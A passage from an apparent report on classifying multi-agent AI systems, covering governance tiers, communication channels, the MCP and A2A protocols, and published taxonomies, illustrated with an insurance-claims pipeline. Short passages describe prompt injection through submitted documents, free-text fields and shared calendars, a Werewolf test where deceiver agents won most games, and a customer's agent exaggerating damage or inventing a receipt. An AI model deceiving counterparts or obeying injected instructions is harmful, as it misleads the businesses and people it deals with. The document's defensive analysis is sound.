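The claims system doesn't fit neatly into any of the nine forms. Its agents have complementary roles and a common goal, like a team, but they made no commitment to each other. If a program runs them in a fixed order, most of the authority belongs to the insurer's developers, who are not agents in the system. For systems like this one, knowing who owns the agents is often more useful than knowing which form they resemble.

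### Three governance tiers

In August 2026 Reid and colleagues proposed a classification based on ownership. Its three tiers depend on the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Governance here means the controls and arrangements through which a principal directs and limits its agents and remains accountable for them.

| Tier | What binds the agents | How trust is established | Who can apply controls |
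|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The decisions of one organisation that deploys them all | By provenance: the organisation knows where each agent came from | That organisation, across the whole system |
| Federated | An agreement between organisations, and the infrastructure they share | By mediation: the agreement or a platform vouches for participants | Each organisation for its own agents; the parties to the agreement or the platform for what passes between them |
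| Open | No common framework, apart from standards that some participants adopt voluntarily | By verification, where that is possible; otherwise there is none | Each organisation for its own agents only; anything wider needs collective action |

The insurer's five agents are under singular governance. The insurer can change their instructions, read their logs and switch them off. Renting a model from a supplier doesn't change the tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the insurer and the supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

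If a repair firm's agent takes over the damage estimates under a contract, the system moves to the federated tier. The insurer no longer controls the estimator, but it can ask for the contract to define terms, require joint tests and say how disputes will be settled. The shared software can also reject messages that lack required fields. Without agreed definitions, "authorised" could mean that the insurer has agreed to pay for a repair or that the customer has told the garage to begin it. Some actions also become harder to undo. For example, once the insurer has sent a customer's photographs to the firm, it needs the firm's cooperation or a legal process to get them deleted.

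Federated arrangements differ in who sets the rules and whether the participants' interests align. The insurer and the repair firm could write their own contract or join a claims platform that sets the terms, and their interests conflict over the price. Contributors who use coding agents on the same open-source project share an interest in working code and accept the maintainers' review. Horling and Lesser's "federation" is a different concept, in which a delegate speaks for a group of agents and one company can own all the agents. Federated governance needs common rules but no such delegate.

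In the open tier, an agent may meet another whose owner, goals and design are unknown. Past good behaviour is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted, because a hostile agent can cooperate until the stakes are high. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a 2025 test based on the party game Werewolf, in which the agents playing deceivers won 70% of games, although competent human players find the game roughly balanced. An agent with a bad reputation can also return under a new name.

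Organisations that still want to work in the open tier have two main options. They can restrict an agent to a narrow job with few tools, so that a hostile counterpart has little to gain, or they can give it more freedom and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. The second option is still immature. Technical standards for verifiable credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials to agents. Websites had a similar problem with encryption certificates until Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. Payments are further along. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases, which the merchant and the banks can each see were made by an agent.

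The definition by minimum governance can be written as a formula. Let g(i, j) be 2 if agents i and j are under singular governance, 1 if they are under federated governance and 0 if no common framework binds them. Then

tier = min g(i, j), over all linked pairs (i, j)

One open link therefore puts a whole system in the open tier, even if a hundred other links are internal. This classification is a sensible warning, since a malicious instruction can enter through one link and travel along the others. But it is too coarse for choosing controls, because the insurer keeps full authority over its internal links. Recording g for each link as well as the system's minimum avoids this problem.

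The tiers also depend on what counts as an organisation. Reid and colleagues extend the term to any unit with its own authority, such as a division or a team. Two departments of the insurer that run their agents under separate rules could then be in the federated tier. Ownership doesn't determine goals. The insurer owns both its test agent and its fraud check, yet their goals are opposed, and agents with different owners can share a goal.

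### When a customer's agent files the claim

Systems built for human customers are the hardest to classify. If a customer asks a personal AI assistant to file a motor claim, the assistant completes the form, attaches the photographs and answers the intake agent's questions. The insurer's table still lists five agents and eight links, but the actual system has six agents and ten links, because the assistant sends information to the intake agent, which can ask it for missing papers.

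Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may wrongly place such systems in the singular tier. A system is federated if the customer has logged in, has agreed to terms that cover the use of agents, and can be relied on to keep to those terms. Otherwise it is open. Reid and colleagues' examples of claims systems could all run on the same software, but their classification depends heavily on who files the claim. The paper uses an internal claims pipeline to illustrate control by a single organisation, lists Allianz's Project Nemo under federated governance, and includes claims agents among its examples for the open tier, where another agent may have written the documents.

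Customers' agents have begun to reach insurers, although most of the evidence doesn't concern new claims. Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026) reports a warning from one American company. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) describes consumers who send agents to collect quotes and compare premiums, and insurers that open their sales channels to these agents under certain conditions. Li mentions an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, that escalated a dispute with an insurer. The insurer then reopened an investigation. Li takes this case from a company's blog and doesn't name the insurer, so it shows at most that this can happen.

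An outside agent can cause errors even if everyone is honest. Suppose the form again gives the date of the accident as 3/5, and this time the intake agent asks whether that means 3 May or 5 March. A customer who was in the accident can answer. The assistant may have only the same form, and may still reply "5 March" with no sign of doubt. The insurer's precaution works only if the question is answered by someone with direct knowledge of the accident.

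Goals also change, because the insurer's five agents share the goal of a correct decision, while the customer's assistant acts for someone who gains from a larger payment. Both sides want a quick settlement, so their goals are mixed. If the assistant was instructed to get as much money as possible, it might describe old scratches as new damage even though the customer never asked it to lie.

The insurer can't reliably tell which claims come from agents. It could offer agents a separate entrance, but an undeclared agent can still use the one for humans. Tests meant to distinguish people from machines inconvenience customers, and capable agents increasingly pass them. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, lets an agent identify itself to a website with a cryptographic signal, but a missing signal doesn't show that a claim came from a person, because only agents whose operators adopt the standard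 will send one.

It is therefore safer to treat the link into intake as open for every claim and the internal links as singular. The existing roles already help. Intake can't open the policy database, and no agent can pay a claim, so a misleading message can't produce a payment without a human's approval. The insurer could also limit how many claims one account may file, treat instructions in submitted documents as data, and have testers play the part of a hostile customer's agent. The insurer can't change the instructions of a customer's agent, read its logs or switch it off.

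Some cases remain unclear under any definition. If a customer has a chatbot write the description of the accident and then pastes it into the form, the customer has decided to submit it, but the text may reach the intake agent unchanged. Under the broad definition, this is a link if the chatbot counts as an agent, because the chatbot has affected the intake agent. The distinction hardly matters for the insurer's controls, because the text carries the same risk either way.

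Responsibility for an agent is more settled than control of it. Li cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law should hold the people or companies behind them responsible. On that view, the customer is responsible for a receipt that the assistant invented, even if the customer never saw it. It is harder to prove where the receipt came from, because the insurer's logs begin when the file arrives and the customer may have kept no logs.

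The insurer's diagram showed only agents, so it left out the customer, who was a person. Adding a node for "whoever files the claim", with two links to intake and the owner marked as unknown, would make the diagram correct whether the customer is a person or an agent.

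## Channels, message formats and protocols

A claimant might reach the intake agent through a web form with fixed fields, and the agent might reply with an email in ordinary prose. These channels differ in medium and format. The medium determines who can read the information and how long it lasts, while the format determines how much of it software can check before an agent acts on it.

### Four kinds of medium

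| Medium | Who can read it | Can readers tell who wrote it? | Does it keep the order? | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The receiver | Usually, because software adds the sender's name | Often for one sender, but not across several | None after the run, unless software logs the messages |
| Shared message pool or blackboard | Every agent with access to the pool | Yes, if each entry has an author | Yes, if agents can only add entries at the end | All entries, until someone trims the pool |
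| Shared files and memory | Every agent with permission to read | Only if the store records authors | No, a new version replaces the old one | The latest version, and earlier ones if the store keeps them |
| Traces in the environment | Every agent that can observe the change | Often not | No, only the present state is visible | The change itself, until something alters it again |

A message pool needs only one connection per agent, but if every agent reads every other agent's entry, a round uses as many tokens as in a complete graph. Developers can reduce the reading by letting agents subscribe to certain types of entry, but an agent may then miss an entry it needs.

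A blackboard is a pool in which agents post parts of a solution for others to extend or correct. The design goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system of the 1970s whose modules posted guesses about sounds, words and phrases. At the insurer, the damage estimate agent could post a repair cost and a second agent could correct the price of one part. Nobody has to decide in advance who should receive the correction, but the decision writer may not read it.

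Shared files can lose information even when every agent does its job correctly. Suppose the policy check agent and the damage estimate agent open the same findings file. The policy check agent adds a clause and saves. Then the damage estimate agent adds a total to the copy it opened earlier and saves, which deletes the clause. Software can prevent this by refusing to save over a file that has changed since the agent opened it. When memory persists between runs, a wrong entry also remains after the run that produced it.

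An agent leaves a trace when it changes the environment for its own task and another agent reacts to the change. For example, one agent books the last courtesy car, and another finds none free and offers its customer a taxi allowance. The second agent sees only that the car has gone, and usually can't tell whether a person or an agent booked it, or why. Biologists call coordination through traces stigmergy, a term first used for termites, which build where other termites have already left soil.

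### Channels that nobody listed

Companies set up calendars and shared documents for people, so these rarely appear on a diagram of agents, even though agents can pass information through them. Suppose a claims handler and a vehicle assessor at the insurer each have an office assistant with access to the department's calendar. The handler asks for an inspection of a car that is "possibly a total loss", and the handler's assistant shortens this to "total loss" in the calendar entry. The assessor's assistant reads the entry while preparing a work list and leaves out the repair estimate, because a written-off car doesn't need one. Neither assistant sent the other a message, so a message log would not show the mistake. If the calendar also accepts invitations from outside, a customer or a garage can add text that both assistants can read.

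A list of access rights is enough to find many of these channels. Let Wᵢₛ be 1 if agent i can write to store s, and Rₛⱼ be 1 if agent j can read from it, with 0 otherwise. The matrix product

L = WR

has a positive entry Lᵢⱼ wherever agent i could affect agent j through at least one store.

In the claims system, intake writes the claim record and the other four agents read it, which gives four links that the communication graph already contains. The fraud check writes flags in the archive, which both it and the damage estimate agent read. This adds two links that the graph lacks. The link from the fraud check to the damage estimate agent closes a loop, because a high estimate on one claim can lead to a fraud flag, and the flag can influence the estimate on the same customer's next claim. The link from the fraud check to itself means that an earlier flag can make it more likely to flag the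 customer again.

The product overstates actual influence, since an agent may never read a file it has permission to open. It also misses any store the insurer leaves out of the table, as might well happen with the calendar. It is safer to build the table by listing everything that each agent's login credentials give it access to. Reid and colleagues call the shared medium that makes a link possible its substrate, and argue that governance has to cover the substrate as well as the links.

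### Free text and fixed forms

Reid and colleagues use a travel booking to illustrate the difference between free text and a form. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney for a conference the following week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot can look up the dates and the venue, but another agent makes the booking.

In one version, the chatbot passes on the request in plain text, accurately but without a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office. That is usually true, and nothing in the message contradicts it, so the agent buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. In the other version, the chatbot fills in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. The booking agent finds two fields empty and has the chatbot ask the contractor before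 booking.

The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and Reid and colleagues concede that the first system may seem badly designed. It still shows why a form helps. The chatbot had no more information in the second version, but the empty fields showed what was missing, and even a simple program could have detected them.

The form has this benefit only if its designer foresaw that the departure airport matters and the chatbot leaves the field empty when it doesn't know the answer. If the chatbot fills in the airport nearest head office because most travellers leave from there, it makes the same guess one step earlier, and the booking agent receives a complete form. The company could label each value as stated by the traveller, looked up by the chatbot or inferred by the chatbot. Reid and colleagues recommend a related measure, a log of what each agent inferred from a message as well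 as what it received.

Free text can carry information that no designer foresaw. For example, someone making an insurance claim might mention that the other driver changed the number plates before the police came. The insurer's form has no field for this, so an intake agent that only fills in fields would drop it. A notes field would keep it, but would also allow ambiguous wording and hidden instructions, which a date field can't hold.

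### Values that are valid but false

A completed form can still contain false information. The misread accident date of 5 March, for example, passes both format and range checks. Reid and colleagues suggest testing the data at each handoff with fixed rules like these, or with a separate model that flags implausible values.

The most useful test compares the value with evidence from another source. If the photographs date from May, the insurer has reason to doubt an accident in March, because the camera recorded its date independently of the customer's handwriting. Checking the accident date against the policy's start in April would also flag the claim, but it can't distinguish a misread date from a real accident before the cover began.

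### What MCP and A2A standardise

Agents from different developers need either a common protocol or custom software to connect them. OpenAI introduced function calling in 2023, which let language models call tools before any shared protocol existed. But each framework described its tools in its own way, so developers needed adapters to reuse them in other frameworks, according to *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025).

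The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, standardises the connection between an agent and its tools or data. The owner of a tool runs a server that provides the tool's name and a schema, which is a formal description of the input the tool accepts. Any agent with an MCP client can then call the tool. Since July 2026 an input schema can include alternatives and conditions, so the insurer's estimating tool could require either a list of damaged parts or a reason why there is none.

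The same version removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, a client that called a tool over the web first opened a session and sent the session's ID with every later request. Now each request contains everything the server needs. If a server has to store something between requests, such as a shopping basket, it can return an ID for it, which the model includes in later calls. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this is often more powerful than hidden session data because the model can see the ID and use it across tools. The ID can also link agents. If one agent sends the basket's ID to another, both may be able to change the basket unless the server checks who is calling.

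MCP connects each agent only to a tool, but it can still link agents to each other. Two agents that save notes on the same server can read each other's notes. A tool may also be run by an agent, like the worker that the decision writer calls as estimate_damage. The protocol alone therefore doesn't show whether a link connects two agents.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes four main objects. An agent card describes an agent and how to reach it, a message carries content between the agents, a task is a unit of work, and an artifact is the task's output. The delegating agent has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, which suits companies that want to collaborate without revealing how their agents work. A2A is often used with the Model Context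 Protocol (MCP). The A2A Project describes applications whose agents communicate through A2A while each one reaches its own tools through MCP.

### One A2A task from discovery to completion

Suppose the decision writer needs a damage estimate from the repair firm's agent and the two have never exchanged a message.

1. The insurer's software fetches the agent card from a standard location on the repair firm's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the formats it accepts, the login method and the available connections in order of preference. The software uses the first connection it supports.
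2. The decision writer sends a message with three parts: a sentence asking for the cost of repair, the claim record as structured data, and the photographs as files. The firm's server creates a task with its own ID and marks it "submitted", then "working".
3. The insurer's software can ask for the status at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates, or give the firm's server an address to notify. By default, the original call doesn't return until the task ends or needs something from the sender. For an estimate that takes two days, the software should therefore ask for an immediate return.
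4. The firm's agent finds no picture of the damaged door and changes the status to "input required". The decision writer finds the picture in the claim record and sends it with the same task ID.
5. The agent attaches an artifact with an itemised list and a total, and the server marks the task "completed". The decision writer can no longer send messages to this task, so a question about the total has to start a new one.

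The task could also end as "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "rejected" to mean that the agent has decided not to do the work, either at the start or after looking into it, so refusal is an ordinary outcome in A2A.

A2A messages carry less meaning than those of KQML or FIPA ACL. An A2A message has a field for which side sent it but none for whether it is a request, a proposal or a report, so the receiver has to work that out from the text. Structured data can be any valid JSON, a common text format for data, so the two companies still have to agree on whether "total" includes tax. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) quotes Luca Muscariello of Cisco, who calls A2A a "syntactic layer" and expects richer shared meanings to come later.

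Practical use has exposed other gaps. Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialists in its assistant behind A2A. Its engineers report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. The insurer, for example, could receive a total of 3,200 dollars without learning which price list the repair firm's agent used. Eon would still choose A2A over writing a separate interface for each specialist.

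### Five dimensions for comparing protocols

Sander and colleagues classify protocols along five dimensions, which separate MCP from A2A on all but the last.

| Dimension | Possible values | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty: what the agent connects to | Agent, context (tools and data), hybrid | Context | Agent |
| Payload: what the messages contain | Structured data and artifacts, conversation, hybrid | Structured data and artifacts | Hybrid |
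| Interaction state: whether a unit of work persists across messages | Stateless, session state | Stateless | Session state |
| Discovery: how an agent finds the other side | Static, centralised, partially centralised, decentralised, hybrid | Static | Centralised |
| Schema flexibility: whether the message structure can vary | Single, multiple, evolving | Multiple | Multiple |

Some of these labels are not clear-cut. Sander and colleagues chose their nine protocols in July 2025 and labelled MCP stateless, but the version from November 2025 still used sessions. The July 2026 version fits the label better, although an optional extension lets a server return a task ID that the client can use to check or cancel long-running work. A2A counts as centralised because agents may publish their cards in a registry. According to Ghumare, however, clients normally look first at the standard location on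 the agent's own website, which requires no registry.

All seven protocols in the sample that connect agents to each other keep session state and can carry both text and structured data. They differ more in schema flexibility. In Agora, a research protocol from Oxford, two agents begin in natural language and can then negotiate a more efficient format. The negotiation itself uses tokens, so it saves tokens overall only when exchanges are repeated. If the insurer's agent and the repair firm's agent used 6,000 tokens to agree on a form that saved 300 tokens per claim, they would break even after 20 claims. Sander and colleagues relate this to a trade-off that Agora's developers identified, in which no protocol can maximize versatility, efficiency and ease of adoption at once.

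Sander and colleagues considered a dimension for which side may start an exchange but rejected it, partly because most protocols had the same value. That dimension would be useful for a safety analysis. Since July 2026, an MCP server may ask the client for input only while it is processing a request from that client, so a tool can't start an exchange with a user. The taxonomy also has no dimension for security. Sander and colleagues found that privacy safeguards and policy enforcement were largely absent from all nine protocols.

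### Versions and adoption in 2026

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. The first stable version of A2A, 1.0, came out in March 2026 and changed enough details that most guides from 2025 no longer work. A2A treats a request that doesn't specify a version as 0.3, so an outdated client may get an error from an agent that supports only 1.0.

The number of competing protocols has fallen. In May 2025 Ehtesham and colleagues recommended that developers adopt MCP first, then IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, A2A and finally the Agent Network Protocol, which lets agents find each other on the open internet without a central registry. IBM's protocol merged into A2A three months later. In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Newer protocols mostly add functions instead of competing with these two. For example, the Agent Payments Protocol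 handles purchase authorisation, and more than 60 organisations supported it by April 2026.

MCP is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the MCP development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of developers is much smaller.

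Evidence on A2A is more mixed. More than 150 organisations supported it in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) also describes a large consumer use by Huawei, which has made A2A the standard connection between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps.

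An organisation can support a standard without using it much. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The consultancy Emerton Data uses MCP heavily but A2A much less, according to TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*. Emerton automates one process at a time for its clients, and most of these clients are still building agents for single tasks. Such agents need access to data and tools but have no other agents to delegate to.

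## Published taxonomies applied to the same three systems

Sander and colleagues' protocol taxonomy covers only how agents connect. Several surveys classify whole systems, but they don't always use words such as "centralised" and "hierarchical" in the same sense. Applying each scheme to the same systems makes the differences easier to see.

In the claims system, a program runs the five agents in a fixed order. In a coding assistant, a main agent divides a programming task among workers. The workers report only to the main agent, but they all edit one repository, where the project's code is stored. In a refund conversation, a customer's personal assistant asks an online shop's service agent for a refund, and the two agents write to each other in ordinary English.

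### Five schemes and their purposes

The simplest schemes are single lists of structures. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, sorted early systems, mostly from 2023, into four structures. In a layered structure, agents occupy levels and communicate mainly within their own level or with the next one. In a centralised structure, one agent or a small group coordinates the communication. In a decentralised structure, agents communicate directly as peers. The fourth structure is the shared message pool. They wrote the survey to give newcomers an overview of a young field. Parts of it are now dated, but researchers still use its four classes.

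*Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys how developers build agents, how agents collaborate and how they improve. It groups multi-agent systems into three classes. Under centralised control, a controller assigns the work and the other agents may communicate only with it. Decentralised agents interact directly, by revising each other's finished answers or by open discussion. Hybrid systems combine the two in a pattern that is fixed or changes during the work. Arunkumar and colleagues, who write for engineers, distinguish chains, stars and meshes. They also include the workflow graph, in which a developer specifies the steps and the permitted transitions between them.

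Other schemes describe a system along several dimensions. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, offer a framework for analysing and designing collaboration:

- The type is cooperation, competition or a mixture that they call coopetition.
- The strategy rests on fixed rules, on roles, or on a model of what other agents are likely to do.
- The structure is centralised, decentralised or hierarchical.
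- The coordination is static or dynamic.

Tran and colleagues apply the first three to each "collaboration channel", which is a set of agents that work together in one way. They apply the fourth to how a system creates and orders its channels. In a debate before a judge, for instance, the two debaters compete with each other and cooperate with the judge, so the system contains two types of channel.

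*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) compares designs on five axes: who has control, which way information flows, whether roles are fixed or emerge during the work, whether some layers plan further ahead than others, and whether the communication links can change. Its examples include power grids and oilfields.

### The three systems under each scheme

None of these schemes was written with the three systems in mind, so the table applies their definitions.

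| Scheme | Claims system | Coding assistant | Refund conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Layered | Centralised, with some features of a shared pool | Decentralised |
| Tran and colleagues | Cooperation; role-based or rule-based; hierarchical; static | Cooperation; role-based; centralised or hierarchical; dynamic | Coopetition; perhaps model-based; decentralised; dynamic |
| Luo and colleagues | No clear class; centralised is the nearest | Centralised, or hybrid if the repository counts as communication | Decentralised |
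| Moore | No agent in control; information flows towards the decision writer; fixed roles; one timescale; static links | Centralised control; tasks go down and reports come up; roles assigned during the run; two timescales; changing links | Decentralised control; information flows between peers; fixed roles; one timescale; a link that forms on demand |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Workflow graph, or loosely a chain | Star | One-to-one mesh |

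The claims system is the hardest to classify because a program controls it, and most of the schemes are designed for systems in which an agent is in control or the agents share control. Luo and colleagues' centralised class requires a controller that allocates tasks, and their decentralised class requires agents that organise themselves. The claims agents do neither. However, Luo and colleagues classify MetaGPT as centralised, and it also has a fixed sequence of roles, so there is precedent for calling the claims system centralised even though it doesn't meet the definition. The workflow graph fits easily because it describes rules that a developer wrote.

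"Layered" and "hierarchical" also differ more than they seem to. For a layered structure, Guo and colleagues require only levels with distinct roles, which the claims agents have. For a hierarchical one, Tran and colleagues also mention levels of authority, but no claims agent can give another an order. Tran and colleagues' role-based and rule-based strategies overlap here as well, since each agent has a role and a fixed rule determines when it runs.

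For the coding assistant, the disagreement is mostly about whether to count the repository, through which workers can affect each other without sending messages. The system is a star if only messages count, but if files count too, the workers influence each other directly, which breaks Luo and colleagues' condition that they communicate only with the controller. The shared message pool nearly describes the repository, but a pool contains messages that agents choose to publish, whereas the repository contains the product itself. Choosing between "centralised" and "hierarchical" is a separate problem, because a main agent with one level of workers is both the centre of a star and the top of a two-level hierarchy. If the workers could start workers of their own, "hierarchical" would be the better label.

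The refund conversation gets nearly the same label in all five schemes, but that label leaves out the most important facts, which are that the shop's agent and the customer's assistant have different owners and partly opposed interests. Arunkumar and colleagues, for example, use "one-to-one mesh" both for this conversation and for CAMEL, a research system in which two agents play complementary roles to solve a task together. Tran and colleagues' type does record the opposed interests, but none of the five schemes records the owners.

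*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) separates closed multi-agent systems, which operate under one control plane, from interoperable ones, in which agents from different developers find and work with each other. The refund conversation is interoperable. This division resembles Reid and colleagues' governance tiers, but it puts companies that have a contract with each other in the same class as strangers.

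### Overlaps and gaps

Nickerson and colleagues' procedure requires categories that exclude each other and cover every case. In a useful scheme, two people should also classify the same system the same way, and the class should predict something about the system.

Guo and colleagues' own table can be used to check their categories for overlaps and gaps. Of its 31 entries, five have two structures and seven have none. One of the five shouldn't count as an overlap, because it is a study that deliberately compared several structures. But three of the four debate systems are listed as both centralised and decentralised, and MetaGPT is listed as both layered and a shared pool. The seven gaps may not be a fault of the categories, since Guo and colleagues left a feature blank when the original work didn't mention it.

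Tran and colleagues' survey lists ChatDev under decentralised structures in the text and under hierarchical ones in a table. Such overlaps arise partly because the survey defines "centralised" in two ways. In the text, it means that every agent connects to a central agent, while in the table it means that a central agent makes the decisions. A system with an orchestrator meets both definitions, but one with only an aggregator meets just the first.

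Luo and colleagues avoid some overlap with a hybrid class, but it is very broad. It contains both CAMEL's pair of agents and DyLAN, a network that ranks its agents during a run and drops the least useful. Arunkumar and colleagues start with three patterns but add "workflow graph", "dynamic graph" and "hierarchical" to label nine frameworks. Their categories also overlap, since a chain is a simple workflow graph. Wu and colleagues openly accept such overlap and describe their "graph" class as a general form that can represent all their others.

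Moore doesn't aim for exclusive categories and says the five axes are not entirely independent. Most are ranges. The contract net, for example, lies between fixed and emergent roles, because each task has a manager but a different agent can manage the next one. The communication axis has a less deliberate problem. Moore defines it as static or dynamic but then describes it with shapes, such as a star for auctions and a mesh for consensus methods, so two careful readers could give different kinds of answer.

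Tran and colleagues' scheme probably leaves out the fewest systems, since it can describe each set of collaborating agents separately. But a system with three such sets gets three descriptions and no single class.

### Whether two people would agree

Nobody appears to have run a proper test of agreement for these schemes. It would require at least two people to classify the same systems from the same documents without seeing each other's answers. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

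κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 70 of 100 systems and chance alone would produce 40 agreements, κ would be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance.

Published labels for well-known frameworks give a rough idea of the problem. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 2* (Meiklejohn, 2026) applies Tran and colleagues' dimensions to seven systems, so readers can compare two uses of the same scheme.

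| Framework | Guo and colleagues | Tran and colleagues | Meiklejohn, with Tran's dimensions | Luo and colleagues | Arunkumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Layered and shared pool | Decentralised | Centralised pool | Centralised | Chain |
| ChatDev | Layered | Decentralised and hierarchical | Hierarchical pipeline | No label | Chain |
| CAMEL | No label | Hierarchical | Decentralised pair | Hybrid | One-to-one mesh |
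| DyLAN | Layered | Hierarchical | No label | Hybrid | Dynamic graph |
| AutoGen | No label | No label | Configurable | Decentralised | Star or mesh |

Some of these differing labels are compatible. ChatDev can be both layered and a chain, because the two labels come from different lists. But MetaGPT can't be both centralised and decentralised in the same sense, so each label probably describes a different part of it. MetaGPT's agents work in a fixed sequence, read from a common pool and have specialised roles, so a person who looks mainly at the pool will choose a different label from one who looks at the roles.

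Meiklejohn uses the same categories as Tran and colleagues, so their disagreement is more worrying. Both classify Generative Agents, a simulated town, as decentralised, but they give different structures for MetaGPT and CAMEL. Meiklejohn had read Tran and colleagues' survey, which should have made agreement more likely. Still, three systems are too few to estimate how often people would differ.

AutoGen supports several topologies, so "configurable" is probably the most accurate label for it. A specific topology class describes a particular system built with AutoGen rather than AutoGen itself.

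The evidence is better on whether software can assign the classes. Liu and colleagues' program, which infers a system's structure from its logs, chose the correct one of Guo and colleagues' four classes for 93.8% of 851 logs. This figure overstates the program's accuracy for two reasons. Liu and colleagues included a log only if three sources agreed on its class: the framework's own paper, a mapping based on Guo and colleagues' survey, and a vote by language models. This removed many of the doubtful cases. Each of the three frameworks in the collection also had only one structure, so any clue to which framework produced a log could reveal its class.

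When Liu and colleagues built all four structures in one framework, the program's accuracy fell to 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 89.2% for centralised systems but 56.9% for shared pools. Pools may be harder because it is easier to tell from a log who posted a message than who read it. The program also misclassified some ChatDev runs as centralised when the first agent coordinated more than the design called for, and a person reading those logs might well make the same mistake.

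### Whether a class predicts failures

Only Guo and colleagues' classes have been directly tested for a link to type of failure. In the same 851 logs, Liu and colleagues found a strong statistical association between structure and type of failure (χ² = 409.9). Agents in layered systems more often withheld or ignored information. Centralised systems had more trouble checking results. Agents in systems with shared pools more often departed from the task's specification or acted in ways that didn't match their stated reasoning. The collection contained no decentralised systems, but in separate tests of such systems, agents tended to step outside their roles.

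The main weakness is that structure and framework can't be separated in these logs, because all the layered runs came from ChatDev, all the centralised ones from Magentic and all the shared-pool ones from MetaGPT. A fault in ChatDev's prompts would therefore look like a property of layered systems. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern in the runs they built within one framework. This makes it less likely that differences between frameworks explain the pattern, but it doesn't show how large the effect of structure is.

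They also tested whether knowing the class helps a language model diagnose failures. They gave the model the class, a short description of its typical problems and the rate of each failure type in earlier logs of that class. A small model's score rose from 0.173 to 0.350, where 1 is perfect, and a stronger model's rose from 0.372 to 0.399. But each class's failure rates came from a single framework, so the gains may partly reflect information about the framework rather than the class. In another collection, with more frameworks and deliberately inserted faults, the scores rose only from 0.304 to 0.321 and from 0.320 to 0.356. The class seems to carry some information about failures, but probably much less than the small model's doubled score suggests.

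Kim and colleagues measured how performance differs among their five architectures. No one seems to have tested the schemes of Tran, Luo, Moore and Arunkumar and their colleagues in a comparable way. Tran and colleagues list advantages and disadvantages of each structure, for instance that a centralised system may collapse if its central agent fails. This is a reasonable inference from the shape of the graph, but it would take measurements to find out how often central agents fail in practice.

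### Systems that change form

A single label is also accurate only if the system keeps the same form throughout a run. A coding assistant may begin as one agent that reads the task, become a star when it starts four workers, and return to one agent to combine their changes, so "star" describes only the middle of the run.

Moore gives the example of self-driving vehicles that choose a temporary leader while they travel as a group, then return to individual control. Luo and colleagues describe MDAgents, which assesses the difficulty of each task, then gives easy ones to a single agent and harder ones to a group, so its form depends on the task. *TodyComm* (2026) presents a method that, like ACTS, changes the communication links from round to round.

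The usual solution is to label such systems "dynamic". Readers then know that the structure changes, but not whether the system alternates between two known forms or can create links nobody anticipated. For the coding assistant, it is more informative to record the sequence "single agent, star, single agent" and the event that causes each change. An inspector then knows that workers can overwrite each other's files only during the star phase.

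### Labels and profiles

A profile gives a system one value for each dimension instead of a single class. Tran and colleagues' four dimensions allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, compared with three labels for structure alone. The next table profiles the three systems by graph, control flow, roles, ownership and channel.

| Dimension | Claims system | Coding assistant | Refund conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
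| Graph | Eight one-way links; further links through the archive | A star; further links through the repository | One two-way link |
| Control flow | A program fixes the order | The main agent decides | The two agents take turns, and either can stop |
| Roles | Fixed, with separate permissions and a common goal | Assigned during the run, with a common goal | Buyer and seller, with mixed goals |
| Ownership | One insurer | One company or user | The shop and the customer |
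| Channel | A fixed form and a shared archive | Free text and shared files | Free text |

A profile can record a change that leaves a system's labels the same. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant gives each worker a separate copy of the repository and has the main agent merge the copies at the end. The assistant is still a star and centralised, but the workers can no longer disturb each other's files during the run, and conflicting edits now appear at the merge. In the profile, the channel entry changes and the extra links disappear from the graph entry.

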